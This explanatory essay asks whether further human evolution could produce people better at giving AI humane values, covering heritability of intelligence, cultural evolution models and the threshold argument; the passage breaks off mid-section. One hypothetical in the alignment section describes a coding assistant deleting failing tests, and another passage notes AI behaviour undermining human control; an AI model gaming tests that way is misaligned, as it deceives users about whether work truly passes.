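# Could further human evolution make people better at giving AI humane values?

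## The argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence pursue the goals and values its makers intend. Most work on it concerns how to train and test the machines, but a few writers have asked about the people doing the work. Humans invented computers about 300,000 years after their species appeared, using brains that had evolved for other purposes, and they are still evolving. After thousands or millions more years of selection, their descendants might be more intelligent than anyone alive now, or more concerned for others, and so might be better at building AI with humane values.

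The idea has no settled academic literature. It appears, often in passing, in forum posts, blog essays and books about AI. But it rests on biology that geneticists have studied for about a century, measuring how far traits run in families and how they respond to selection. Much of the argument can therefore be checked, though few people have done so.

### Why anyone asks

Part of the motive for the argument is doubt about people's current abilities. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment is probably solvable, but that people aren't intelligent enough for their belief in a solution to be good evidence that it works. They compare the problem to alchemy. Knowing how to make gold from lead with nuclear physics ought to feel different from being excited about a recipe,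 but alchemists reliably mistook excitement for knowledge. In most fields, experiments eventually correct such mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a mistake with a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

They are among the most pessimistic people in the field, and many researchers would give different odds. The difficulty is more widely recognised. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge to safety testing. It adds that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight.

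People's character is also in doubt, and it matters because someone who knew exactly how to make an AI obey could use it for bad ends. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), a blog essay, notes that people already know they have selfish drives for power and status, that clever sociopaths can plan elaborate betrayals, and that great wealth or power tends to corrupt whoever holds it. The essay uses these facts to argue against the hope that a "successor species" of enhanced humans would come to the rescue. The same facts are equally a reason to wish that the people building AI now were better.

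### Five premises

The argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. Humans have a lot of unused biological headroom, meaning the distance between present human capacities and what human biology could reach through selection or editing.
2. Selection could move people far into that headroom.
3. Natural selection, left to itself, would move them the right way.
4. The people who resulted would align AI better than people today.
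5. Humanity could wait that long at an acceptable cost.

The case for headroom in human intelligence usually starts from history. If humans began building a technological civilization about as soon as any species could, they are probably near the minimum intelligence required. Nick Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence*, as quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, that humans are probably the stupidest species capable of starting such a civilization. A forum post, *human intelligence may be alignment-limited*, offers two hypotheses that cast doubt on this headroom. High intelligence may require a genetic precision that ordinary mutation rates seldom leave intact, or smarter minds may drift further from the goals evolution gave them, until the harm from that drift outweighs the benefit of added capability. But drifting from evolution's goals doesn't necessarily mean drifting from humane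 ones. A couple who use contraception, for example, go against evolution's goals without becoming less humane.

Even if evolution could change people a great deal, it might not make them kinder, because natural selection will produce kinder people only where they leave more surviving children. *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the same supplement, treats human empathy as something that happened to evolve in primates. It speculates that ancestral apes developed the mental machinery for imagining other apes, which helped them tell friend from foe, and that selection then repurposed it for imagining themselves. If empathy evolved that way, another hundred thousand years of evolution wouldn't necessarily increase it.

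People disagree about whether more capable humans would align AI better. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned", because even the cleverest share everyone else's emotions and basic prosocial motives. Researchers a step or two smarter than Einstein might also notice when they are rationalizing, and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* argues, by contrast, that society would come to depend on a new population whose values nobody could guarantee. It also holds that the morals people most want AI to have are mainly cultural and passed on through teaching, in which case genetic changes would have little effect on them.

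Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known case for enhancing humans as a route to alignment, but they don't think enhancement can run alongside AI development. They want the leading AI companies shut down first. They also propose using biotechnology, which they hope could work within years or decades, rather than waiting for the much slower process of evolution.

The argument needs all five premises to hold, so its conclusion is less likely than any one of them. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance and treated them as independent would give the conclusion about 17%. But the premises aren't independent. Allowing more time makes it easier to believe that selection could change people a great deal, and harder to believe that the wait is acceptable. Deliberate selection also changes the estimate, because the direction of natural selection no longer matters if breeders or parents choose the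 direction themselves.

### A few thousand years or a million

The question covers two quite different proposals. At 25 years per generation, 3,000 years is 120 generations and a million years is 40,000.

Nearly all the genetic variation that selection could act on over a few thousand years already exists. People's genomes are more than 99% identical but still differ at millions of places, and selection can make some of the existing variants more common and others rarer. This could produce combinations that no living person has. *Interpreting polygenic scores, polygenic adaptation, and human phenotypic differences* (Rosenberg, Edge and colleagues, 2018) names skin pigmentation, the ability to digest milk in adulthood, and adaptation to high altitude as well-known cases of such change in humans. In each of them, selection worked mainly on one gene or a few genes of large effect. It's often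 difficult to establish that selection has acted at all on traits that depend on a great many variants of small effect, such as height. Intelligence is much more like height than like milk digestion in this respect.

Over a million years, new mutations matter too. They could alter brain development in ways that recombining present genetic variants would not, and the descendants might be a new species. One forum commenter has imagined a world state that forbids AI and raises intelligence by a few points a generation over such a span. The longer version leaves more room for improvement, but it also gives values more time to change, so relying on it requires more confidence that the descendants would still care about anything that present people recognise as good.

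### Alignment, and humane as against human values

Suppose a company asks a coding assistant to repair a program, and the assistant instead deletes the tests that the program was failing. The assistant is misaligned with its users in the plainest sense of the word, because it did something they didn't want.

Researchers also use "alignment" in other senses. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes which properties an aligned thing must have from which thing must have them, and suggests that people often disagree about the second while seeming to argue about the first. In the simplest conception it describes, an AI is aligned if it does what people want, so aligning a system means making it better at carrying out tasks. An AI that faithfully helps a dictator find dissidents is aligned by that standard.

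The phrase "humane values" is meant to exclude such cases. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) uses "human" for what people are and "humane" for "that which, being human, we wish we were". He illustrates the difference with an imaginary man called Fred. In the easy case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B, so in the sense that matters he wants box B. In the hard case, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says it's because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he'd be horrified at the plan if he felt less hatred. Wanting Steve dead is one of Fred's human values, but it is ruled out by his humane values, which are the ones he'd endorse on reflection.

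People who reflected on their values might not all reach the same conclusions. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where what someone would want on reflection becomes unpredictable, "muddle" for cases where it contradicts itself, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. At the greatest distance, the present person would find it incomprehensible. Descendants a million years from now could easily be that distant from us, and then it's unclear whether their values would improve on ours or only replace them.

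He also distinguishes goodness from competence. He argues that what the designer wants has no bearing on the outcome unless somebody solves the technical problem of getting a chosen goal into a powerful AI and keeping it there. On this view, people would need to become both kinder and more capable, because with greater capability alone they might succeed at installing the wrong goal.

### Selection and heritability

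In natural selection, inherited traits become more common because their carriers leave more surviving offspring, and nobody chooses the direction. The ability to digest milk in adulthood spread this way among peoples who kept cattle. In deliberate selection, someone picks the parents, embryos or gene variants to change a trait. *the selfish machine*, an essay on whether AI systems evolve, notes that Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with the "methodical selection" of animal breeders before turning to natural selection.

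How much selection can change a trait depends first on how much people differ in it. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation (SD), which test makers set at 15 points for IQ. About one person in 44 scores at least 130, two SDs above average, and about one in 740 scores at least 145, three SDs above.

The argument also depends on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait, within one population in its environment, that is statistically due to genetic differences. The classic way to estimate it is to compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary. Both kinds of twins share a home, so doubling the difference between their correlations for a trait gives a rough figure for the genetic share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* gives an example in which identical twins correlate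 at 0.95 for height and fraternal twins at 0.55. Twice the difference is 0.8, so in this example genetic differences account for 80% of the variation in height, shared upbringing for 15%, and everything else for 5%.

That estimate counts only effects that add up variant by variant, which geneticists call narrow-sense heritability and write as $h^2$. Breeders care about it because parents hand on single variants, and the next generation breaks up many of their lucky combinations. It gives the response to selection, the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next:

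$$R = h^2 S$$

Here $S$ is how far the chosen parents' average is above the population average. If they averaged 10 IQ points above it and $h^2$ were 0.5, their children would average 5 points above it, other things being equal.

One gene variant can affect several traits, which is called pleiotropy. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease. Selecting for intelligence could therefore also change temperament or health, for better or worse.

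None of these calculations identifies a gene. To look for genetic variants linked to a trait, researchers run a genome-wide association study, or GWAS. They compare many people's genomes at up to millions of sites and look for variants that are statistically more common in those who have more of the trait. Since most such variants have tiny effects, researchers add them up into a polygenic score. In an invented example with just two variants, each copy of the first goes with 0.3 cm of extra height and each copy of the second with 0.2 cm less. Someone with two copies of the first and one of the second scores 0.6 minus 0.2, or 0.4 cm, above a person who carries neither. Real scores can use many thousands of variants. An associated variant may not affect the trait itself, because it may only sit near one that does.

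### What heritability doesn't mean

A heritable trait can still be changed. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person whose genes predispose them to high blood lipids, which drugs called statins can lower. A heritability estimate applies to a particular population in its circumstances, and it would change if those circumstances did.

Heritability can also include effects that most people would call environmental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from William Dickens and James Flynn about skill at basketball. Tall, athletic children get more coaching and practice, and identical twins, being alike in build, tend to get similar amounts even when they grow up apart. A twin study would attribute the effects of that coaching and practice to their genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that genes and environments interact too much for anyone to divide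 a trait neatly between them, and most philosophers of biology have agreed with him. They mainly object to treating heritability as an account of causes. Animal breeders use it more modestly, to predict the response to selection, and the evolutionary argument depends on this use, though a prediction many generations ahead still assumes that the environment stays stable.

Heritability within populations also doesn't show whether differences between them are genetic. If you sow one handful of mixed seed in rich soil and another in poor soil, the differences in height within each plot may be almost entirely genetic, while the gap between the plots comes entirely from the soil. Rosenberg and colleagues make the same point about people, and show that polygenic scores don't solve the problem. Most GWAS have used people of European ancestry, so the scores may predict poorly for anyone else, and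 even among Europeans slight differences in ancestry can add up across many variants to create a false gap.

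## Whether humans are near the lowest intelligence that can build AI

The first of the five premises is biological headroom. Bostrom sums up the historical case for it in his remark about the stupidest species able to start a technological civilization. In the same sentence, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, he says that humans filled this niche "because we got there first" and that they are not in any sense optimally adapted to it.

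### The race between culture and genes

The argument depends on a difference in speed. A blog post, Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?* (2018), sets it out plainly. With the gaps filled in, it goes like this:

1. Over millions of years, selection gradually raised the intelligence of humans' ancestors.
2. Eventually they became able to accumulate technology through culture, with each generation learning what the last one knew and adding to it.
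3. Culture changes much faster than genes, so people got from farms to cities, factories and computers before selection could change them much.
4. The people who have computers are therefore about as intelligent as the people who were first able to start. If less intelligence had been enough, their ancestors would have started earlier.

Technically Exists estimates that evolution took about 50 million years and major structural changes to turn the brains of rat-like animals into chimp brains, but only about 5 million years and minor changes to get from there to human brains. It infers that the recent increase in intelligence was gradual and unlikely to have stopped exactly when civilization began.

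Counting in generations of about 28 years shows how uneven the race has been:

| Period | Years | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| From chimp-like to human brains | 5 million | about 180,000 |
| Since farming began | 12,000 | about 430 |
| Since the Industrial Revolution | about 250 | about 9 |
| Since the first electronic computers | about 80 | fewer than 3 |

Meanwhile, culture has sped up. According to Bostrom's figures for economic growth, quoted on organism.earth, human productive capacity a few hundred thousand years ago took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC that much growth took two centuries, and today it takes about ninety minutes.

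The formula for the response to selection, $R = h^2 S$, suggests that 430 generations may be enough for genes to matter. Suppose that in each generation the people who became parents averaged a tenth of an IQ point above their generation's average, and that heritability, $h^2$, was 0.5. Average IQ would then rise by 0.05 points per generation, or about 21 points over 430 generations, but less than half a point over nine. This supports the argument's assumption that the people who built computers were genetically almost the same as the people who built steam engines. The assumption that they were also almost the same as the first farmers is weaker, because it depends on how selection acted in between.

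Reay (2012), in *How minimal is our intelligence?*, credits the essayist Gwern Branwen with a corollary: if civilization had been possible at a lower IQ, people would have built it then, and they'd now face the same problems with less ability to solve them. So it's unsurprising that civilization has produced problems that people find hard. Alignment could easily be one of them. But the corollary supports only a general expectation. How hard alignment is depends on facts about AI, and it could be well within human ability or far beyond it.

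Building AI might also take less intelligence than starting a civilization, if the civilization already exists. The argument suggests only that humans have little more intelligence than they needed to start one. If a population of 8 billion had an average IQ 15 points lower than today's, with the same spread, about one person in 32,000 would still reach the level that now counts as 145. That is about 250,000 people, compared with about 11 million today. Such a population would presumably make slower progress, but it might still build AI eventually.

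### Crows, octopuses and aliens

A species needs more than intelligence to start building technology. Human hands are good at making and using tools, although they originally evolved for climbing trees. In a thought experiment published on 1 April 2024, the blogger Zack Davis imagines less fortunate species, including one like crows that has no hands and one like octopuses that lives underwater, where it can't light fires. With only human-level intelligence, these species might never begin to accumulate technology. More intelligent versions of them might, and by the time they had computers they would be more intelligent than humans are now. That might give them a better chance of aligning AI.

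Davis then draws a conclusion about value, which invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose humans have a 20% chance of aligning AI, the crows have a 60% chance, and failure is worth nothing. Suppose also that, by human standards, a future shaped by the crows is worth half as much as one shaped by humans. The expected value is then 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 if humans build AI and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if the crows do. On these numbers, people who care about human values should wish that the crows had built AI instead.

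Davis warns at the top that the publication date is significant, and much of the essay is an April Fools' joke. It asks when efforts to make AI safe first went wrong and keeps moving the date back, from the founding of OpenAI in 2015 to the ancient Greeks, who failed to discover evolution and breed cleverer descendants. It ends by concluding that the evolution of humans was bad for human values. The point about hands and fire is serious, though, and does not depend on that conclusion. The lowest intelligence that can build AI depends on a species' body and habitat, and humans were lucky in both, so they could start with less intelligence.

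The premise that intelligence can evolve in such bodies is also plausible. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, a forum post on how easily intelligence evolves, points out that octopuses evolved intelligence separately from humans. Their last common ancestor was probably less than a centimetre long. Commenters on the post add that dolphins have no limb for fine work, and that octopuses die after mating and so can't pass culture on to their young.

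But neither animal has become cleverer than humans, despite having had plenty of time. When a handicap delays a species' technology, the species becomes more intelligent only if selection keeps favouring intelligence during the delay. The same condition would apply to humans who put off building AI.

Soares made a related guess about aliens in 2022. He supposed that a fair number of alien species are smarter than humans, more coherent in their thinking or better coordinated when they reach the human level of technology. A hive mind, for instance, would have less need to rush. His wild guess was that about a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves by accident with misaligned AI, and he thought humanity's odds were worse. He admitted that he didn't have much of an argument, only a general sense that the problem is "hard but not that hard". It's difficult to do better with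 only one technological species to observe. His point about coordination does suggest that a species that can agree to take its time may not need to be as clever.

### Climate, crops and diet

The threshold argument assumes that a lack of intelligence held people back. Reay thinks the date of civilization had more to do with food. A city needs crops that people can store to get through famine years. Wheat and barley keep for years, unlike bananas. The Fertile Crescent, the region of the Middle East where cities first appeared, had a wider variety of grains than anywhere else and a long dry season that suited them. Farming took off there when the climate stabilised after the last glacial period, about 12,000 years ago. Progress was gradual after that. People were storing grain in crude stone pits by 9500 BC, and by 6000 BC they had buildings that could keep 80 tons of wheat in good condition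 for at least four years.

An earlier warm period lasted from about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago, but nobody founded a city then. Reay offers an explanation based on diet. Growing brains need a fatty acid called DHA, which early humans got from fish in the lakes and rivers of central Africa. About 80,000 years ago, a genetic change let people make DHA from other foods, which on his account freed them to leave the wet areas and reach the Fertile Crescent. He finds it plausible on its face that people in the earlier warm period weren't yet intelligent enough to found cities, but he sees no evidence for it. He concludes that even if people 100,000 years ago had carried every genetic variant that affects intelligence today, they wouldn't have developed civilization much sooner.

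The part about diet is doubtful. Archaeologists have found remains of modern humans about 100,000 years old at Skhul and Qafzeh, in what is now Israel, so some people reached the edge of the region before the gene is supposed to have appeared. The part about climate has better support. Farming began independently in ten or more places within several thousand years, including Mexico, where people had no contact with the Middle East. It's unlikely that these separate populations all crossed an intelligence threshold at nearly the same time, but the end of the glacial period affected all of them.

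A weaker form of the threshold argument could still hold despite this. The last glacial period lasted about 100,000 years, or 2% of the 5 million years that separate chimp-like brains from human ones. If people were already clever enough to farm when it began, selection could have kept raising their intelligence for about 3,500 generations before it ended. At the average pace of the previous 5 million years, that wouldn't have taken them far past the threshold.

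The more serious possibility is that intelligence had stopped rising long before, because the disadvantages of a larger brain had come to outweigh the benefits. People could then have spent the glacial period well above the threshold and close to their biological limit. If so, something other than intelligence must explain why nobody farmed in the earlier warm period. There may have been too few people.

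### How much numbers and social learning matter

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an influential model of how numbers matter in 2004. He wanted to explain why people in Tasmania lost some of their complex tools after the sea cut the island off from mainland Australia. In the model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few turn out better by luck or insight, and a larger group makes more copies and so gets more chances at a very good one. The average skill of the group changes in each generation by

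$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta(\epsilon + \ln N)$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how far copies tend to fall short, $\beta$ measures how widely they vary, $N$ is the number of learners, and $\epsilon$ is a constant of about 0.58. Skill grows only if $N$ is greater than $e^{\alpha/\beta - \epsilon}$. The group needs about 1,700 learners to avoid losing skill if $\alpha$ is eight times $\beta$, but only about 620 if $\alpha$ is seven times $\beta$.

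If more intelligent people copy more accurately, their $\alpha$ is smaller, so a smaller group of them can accumulate technology. In this model, therefore, there's no single lowest intelligence for starting a civilization. A less intelligent species could start one with more people, and a more intelligent species might fail because its groups were too small or too isolated.

The model is contested. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports Bentley and O'Brien's suggestion that the effect of population size may come from two strong assumptions: that skill follows a particular non-normal distribution, and that learners strongly prefer to copy the most skilled. According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, other critics point to small populations that maintain very complex technologies. Even the Tasmanian case is disputed. The islanders lost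 simple bone tools, but they went on making stone tools, clothes and canoes.

Tests of the general idea have had mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared the toolkits of 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, a 2025 paper that summarises this research, says that cultural complexity tends to rise with the logarithm of population size. But it notes that music and language don't clearly evolve faster in larger populations, and that how a population is connected may matter more than its size.

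One experiment found the opposite of what Henrich's model predicts. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, successive participants made paper planes after learning from one, two or four earlier participants. Of these groups, only those learning from one predecessor made planes that flew further over the generations, and they improved about as much as people who worked alone. The experimenters suspect that seeing several planes at once overwhelmed people's working memory, so they couldn't pick out what was worth copying. If so, individual ability limits how much people can gain from learning from others. However, a paper plane, unlike a computer, is simple enough for one person to work out.

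Other researchers question whether intelligence came before culture. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) models how brains and knowledge might evolve together. A larger brain is a burden but stores more knowledge, which helps its owner survive or have more children. In the simulation, the members of 50 small groups at first knew nothing and, in the main version, learned only by themselves. Under some conditions, learning from others took over and set off a feedback loop in which accumulated knowledge favoured brains that were better at learning it, and those brains accumulated more knowledge.

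The conditions for a human-like take-off were narrow. People had to copy accurately enough for copying to beat working things out alone, and they needed access to others who knew different amounts. Copying is also of little use until somebody knows something worth copying. This is another reason a clever species might never take off. It also complicates the first two steps of the threshold argument, because it suggests that culture was helping to raise human intelligence long before anyone farmed.

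In *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022) apply the same approach to modern societies. They argue that an innovation doesn't depend on a particular innovator, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron. They say most big advances come from lucky accidents and from combining existing ideas, so the rate of innovation depends on how many people are connected, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how varied their knowledge is. Adding people or connections doesn't always help, because large groups are hard to coordinate and closely connected ones tend to conform.

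Individual ability could still matter even if the size and organisation of society explain when civilization began. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues model specialisation by assuming that each person has a limited capacity $b$ for learning and society has $M$ fields of knowledge. Someone who learns a single field reaches skill $b$ in it, while someone who learns every field reaches only $b/M$ in each. Specialists are more skilled, but they have less in common and find it harder to work together. Doubling everyone's $b$ would ease that trade-off by letting people learn twice as many fields to the same depth. People with greater capacity could therefore be better at work that draws on many fields, which may include alignment.

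### What would follow if the claim were true

A child who rides a roller coaster on the first day she is tall enough must be close to the minimum height, and she was presumably still growing when she reached it. It would be an odd coincidence if she stopped growing that day. But nobody could tell from this whether she'll grow another centimetre or another thirty, because the fairground chose the minimum without knowing anything about her.

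The threshold argument also gives only limited support to the idea that human intelligence could rise further. If human intelligence was still rising when civilization began, it probably hadn't reached its limit. But the argument shows only that people didn't need to be more intelligent to start a civilization, not that human biology could produce much greater intelligence. Technically Exists argues that the minimum intelligence for civilization is unlikely to be the maximum that the laws of physics allow. That's almost certainly right, but the relevant limit is for a brain that a woman can give birth to and a body can feed, and evolutionary trade-offs may keep that limit much lower.

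Some writers think the limit is close. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* argues that intelligence based on language has a ceiling, because beyond a certain point natural selection no longer favours further gains. Even if that's correct, it wouldn't rule out deliberate selection, since breeders can favour traits that natural selection doesn't. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspected that AI might hit a wall because the complexity of problems grows exponentially, and that human intelligence might hit it too. This could also explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite having bigger brains than people. AI has improved a great deal since then, which makes a wall at the human level less likely for machines but is only weak evidence about brains.

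Bostrom relies on genetics as well as the threshold argument. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of his second chapter, he thinks genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. That claim depends on how many genetic variants affect intelligence and what they do, which researchers can measure without knowing why farming began when it did.

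The argument also gives no reason to expect that humans have room to become kinder. To accumulate technology, people only have to get along with those they learn from and trade with, and many societies have kept slaves and conquered their neighbours while continuing to invent things. This weakens a moral version of the argument, in which a species may need a minimum of friendliness to start a civilization and humans may be near that minimum. Such a version could draw on Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, who list social tolerance and prosociality among the early changes that may have helped people learn from one another.

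## How much inherited variation there is in cognitive ability

Selection can act only on inherited differences, so how much it could change intelligence depends on how much of the variation in intelligence is genetic. Published estimates of that share range from about 0.16 to 0.8. Some of this range reflects disagreement among researchers, but much of it arises because different methods measure different things.

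Many of the same studies also cover years of schooling, because it's much easier to ask people when they left education than to test them. Schooling is a poor measure of intelligence because it also depends on persistence, money and the schools available. The genetic results for schooling and intelligence differ in ways that matter here.

### Twins and other relatives

Twin studies give the highest estimates of heritability. According to *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, a 2026 study of British children, twin estimates for cognitive ability rise from about 0.2 in infancy to about 0.6 in adulthood. In 2010, Claire Haworth and colleagues published one of the largest twin studies, which pooled 11,000 pairs from four countries and found a heritability of 0.41 at age nine and 0.66 at seventeen. The usual explanation for the rise is that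 older children choose more of their own surroundings. A child who takes to reading gets more books, which increases the effect of a small genetic difference. In 2020, Karri Silventoinen and colleagues pooled data on 193,518 twins and found a heritability of 0.43 for years of schooling, with another 0.31 of the variation due to the surroundings that twins share.

These figures could be too high or too low. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, and this affects test scores, the method counts the effect as genetic. It also overestimates the additive share if variants work in combination, because identical twins share every combination and fraternal twins share few. Assortative mating, the tendency of people to have children with partners like themselves, lowers the estimates because it makes fraternal twins more genetically alike than they would otherwise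 be, which narrows the gap between the two kinds of twins.

Data from other relatives provide a check. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 171,446 pairs of relatives in UK Biobank, a collection of DNA and health data from about half a million British volunteers. Allowing for assortative mating, they estimated heritabilities of 0.41 for both intelligence and schooling.

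### Strangers with slightly similar genomes

Researchers can also estimate heritability from people who aren't related in any ordinary sense. Any two strangers are genetically a little more or less alike than average, and if genes affect a trait, the more similar pairs should also be more similar in the trait. Wainschtein and colleagues measured the genetic similarity of persons $i$ and $k$ as

$$A_{ik} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{(x_{ij}-2p_j)(x_{kj}-2p_j)}{2p_j(1-p_j)}$$

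Here $x_{ij}$ is the number of copies of variant $j$ that person $i$ carries (0, 1 or 2), $p_j$ is how common the variant is, and $M$ is the number of variants. The result is positive when two people tend to differ from the average in the same direction. If effects add up variant by variant, the expected correlation between the two people's trait values is $h^2 A_{ik}$. With a heritability of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.01, the correlation is only 0.003, too small to detect in a single pair. But the study had 347,630 unrelated people, or about 60 billion pairs.

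Most studies of this kind measure only common variants. In the largest one on intelligence, *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias* (October 2026), van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues estimated that common variants account for 23% of the variation in scores on a short reasoning test, which 146,467 UK Biobank volunteers took at their first visit. To enlarge the sample, they predicted scores for people who had never taken the test, using 82 other facts about them, and added results from other studies. With 490,700 people, the estimate fell to 16%, probably because predicted scores contain more noise than measured ones.

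Whole-genome sequencing captures rare variants too. Wainschtein and colleagues used 40 million variants, including some with a frequency of only 0.01%. They estimated heritability at 0.33 for intelligence and 0.35 for schooling. Variants with a frequency below 1% accounted for about 43% of the schooling estimate, the largest share from rare variants among the 34 traits they analysed.

### Comparisons within families

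The best protection against confounding comes from the way parents pass on genes. A mother has two copies of each gene and passes on one at random, so her income, neighbourhood and ancestry have no influence on which one a child gets. If children who received a certain variant do better than siblings who didn't, that variant, or one near it on the same chromosome, is the cause.

In practice, researchers add the parents' genotypes to an ordinary GWAS. This splits the association $\beta$ between a variant and a trait into two parts:

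$$\beta \approx \delta + \alpha$$

The direct effect, $\delta$, is what the variant does to the person who carries it. The remainder, $\alpha$, is the association between a parent's variant and the child's trait even when the child didn't inherit the variant.

*Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025) combined family data from 17 cohorts in this way. Common variants accounted for about 14% of the variation in schooling in an ordinary analysis, but only 7% when the researchers counted direct effects alone. For cognitive performance, the figures were 18.6% and 18.8%.

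An earlier study, *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (Howe and colleagues, 2022), had found a drop for cognition as well. Using 178,076 siblings, it estimated 24% in the ordinary analysis and 14% within families. The two studies' within-family estimates, 14% and 18.8%, are compatible given their margins of error, so the studies differ mainly in their ordinary estimates. Those depend on who takes part. People who took the UK Biobank test had more education than other volunteers, which can hide part of the confounding. When van den Berg and colleagues included more of the volunteers, signs of this bias shrank, and the direct share was still close to the total.

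School tests fall in between. Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues (2026), in *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning*, studied 41,761 Norwegian children together with both parents. Common genetic variants accounted for 31% of the variation in national test scores at age ten, and for 22% once the analysis included the parents' genotypes.

| Method | Intelligence | Years of schooling | Main weakness |
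|---|---|---|---|
| Twins | 0.6 to 0.8 in adults | 0.43 | Identical twins may get more similar treatment |
| Other relatives | 0.41 | 0.41 | Relatives often share surroundings |
| Strangers, whole genomes | 0.33 | 0.35 | Ancestry and geography can inflate it |
| Strangers, common variants | 0.16 to 0.23 | 0.14 | Leaves out rare variants |
| Within families, common variants | 0.19 | 0.07 | Leaves out rare variants and some effects of assortative mating |

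### The dispute over missing heritability

When the first large genome-wide association studies (GWAS) appeared in the late 2000s, the variants they found explained far less of the variation in most traits than geneticists had expected from twin studies. Geneticists called the difference "missing heritability". Some thought the remaining variants existed and could be found with better data. Others suspected that the heritability estimates from twin studies were too high.

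The whole-genome study was supposed to settle the matter. According to *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, partisans on both sides agree that it did but disagree about what it showed. Defenders of the older estimates can point out that sequencing recovered on average 88% of the heritability that Wainschtein and colleagues calculated from relatives. For intelligence, the estimates were 0.33 from sequencing and 0.41 from relatives, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

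Critics can reply that 0.41 is well below the estimates from twin studies. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, a blog post on the critics' side, compares three methods that don't rely on twins. The first is the whole-genome method. The second tests whether siblings who happen to share more than the average half of their varying genes are more alike. The third, applied in Iceland, compares how related people are with how related their parents are. All three put the average heritability at about 30%. According to the post, methods based on kinship count an unknown amount of shared environment as genetic.

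An average over many traits says little about any one of them, though. The 34 traits in the whole-genome study include sleep duration, at 0.13, and height, at 0.71. For intelligence, the quality of the test matters more than either camp's average. The UK Biobank test has only 13 or 14 questions, and according to van den Berg and colleagues, people's scores on different occasions correlate at only about 0.6. Random error in a test isn't heritable, so a noisy test makes the trait look less heritable than it is. The standard correction divides the estimate by the test's reliability:

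$$\frac{0.33}{0.6} \approx 0.55 \qquad \frac{0.41}{0.6} \approx 0.68$$

Those figures are close to the twin estimates. The correction may be too large, since some of the difference between scores on tests taken years apart is real change, not error. The short test also correlates at only about 0.55 with a fuller measure of general ability, so its heritability might differ from that of general intelligence. Still, the correction is a good reason to doubt that the true figure is as low as 0.3. Correcting for error matters much less for schooling, which people report fairly reliably. The twin estimate of 0.43 and the whole-genome estimate of 0.35 for schooling are already fairly close.

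Some heritability may still be missing. Wainschtein and colleagues suggest it could lie in extremely rare variants, long rearrangements of DNA that their method reads poorly, and the roughly 8% of the genome absent from the reference map they used. Interactions between genes could also have inflated the estimate from relatives. *Is missing heritability actually missing?*, a blog post that uses population genetics, argues that rare variants can't account for much more. Variants stay rare mainly when selection against them is strong, and the post estimates that selection on variants that affect the brain is far too weak for that. The 43% share attributed to rare variants for schooling is hard to reconcile with this argument, unless selection is stronger than the post assumes or some confounding remained after the study's corrections.

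About 0.5 is a reasonable working figure for the additive heritability of adult intelligence when it is measured well, and anything from 0.35 to 0.65 is defensible. The choice affects the headroom less than proportionally, because the genetic SD (the spread of people's inherited values for a trait) is the ordinary SD multiplied by the square root of the heritability. For IQ, the genetic SD is about 9 points at a heritability of 0.35, 10.6 at 0.5 and 12 at 0.65. Even 9 points leaves a good deal of variation for selection to work on.

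### What distorts polygenic scores

Heritability shows how much inherited variation exists, but selecting on DNA also requires knowing which variants matter. Polygenic scores take their weights from genome-wide association studies (GWAS), so they include whatever those studies picked up besides the effects of the variants themselves.

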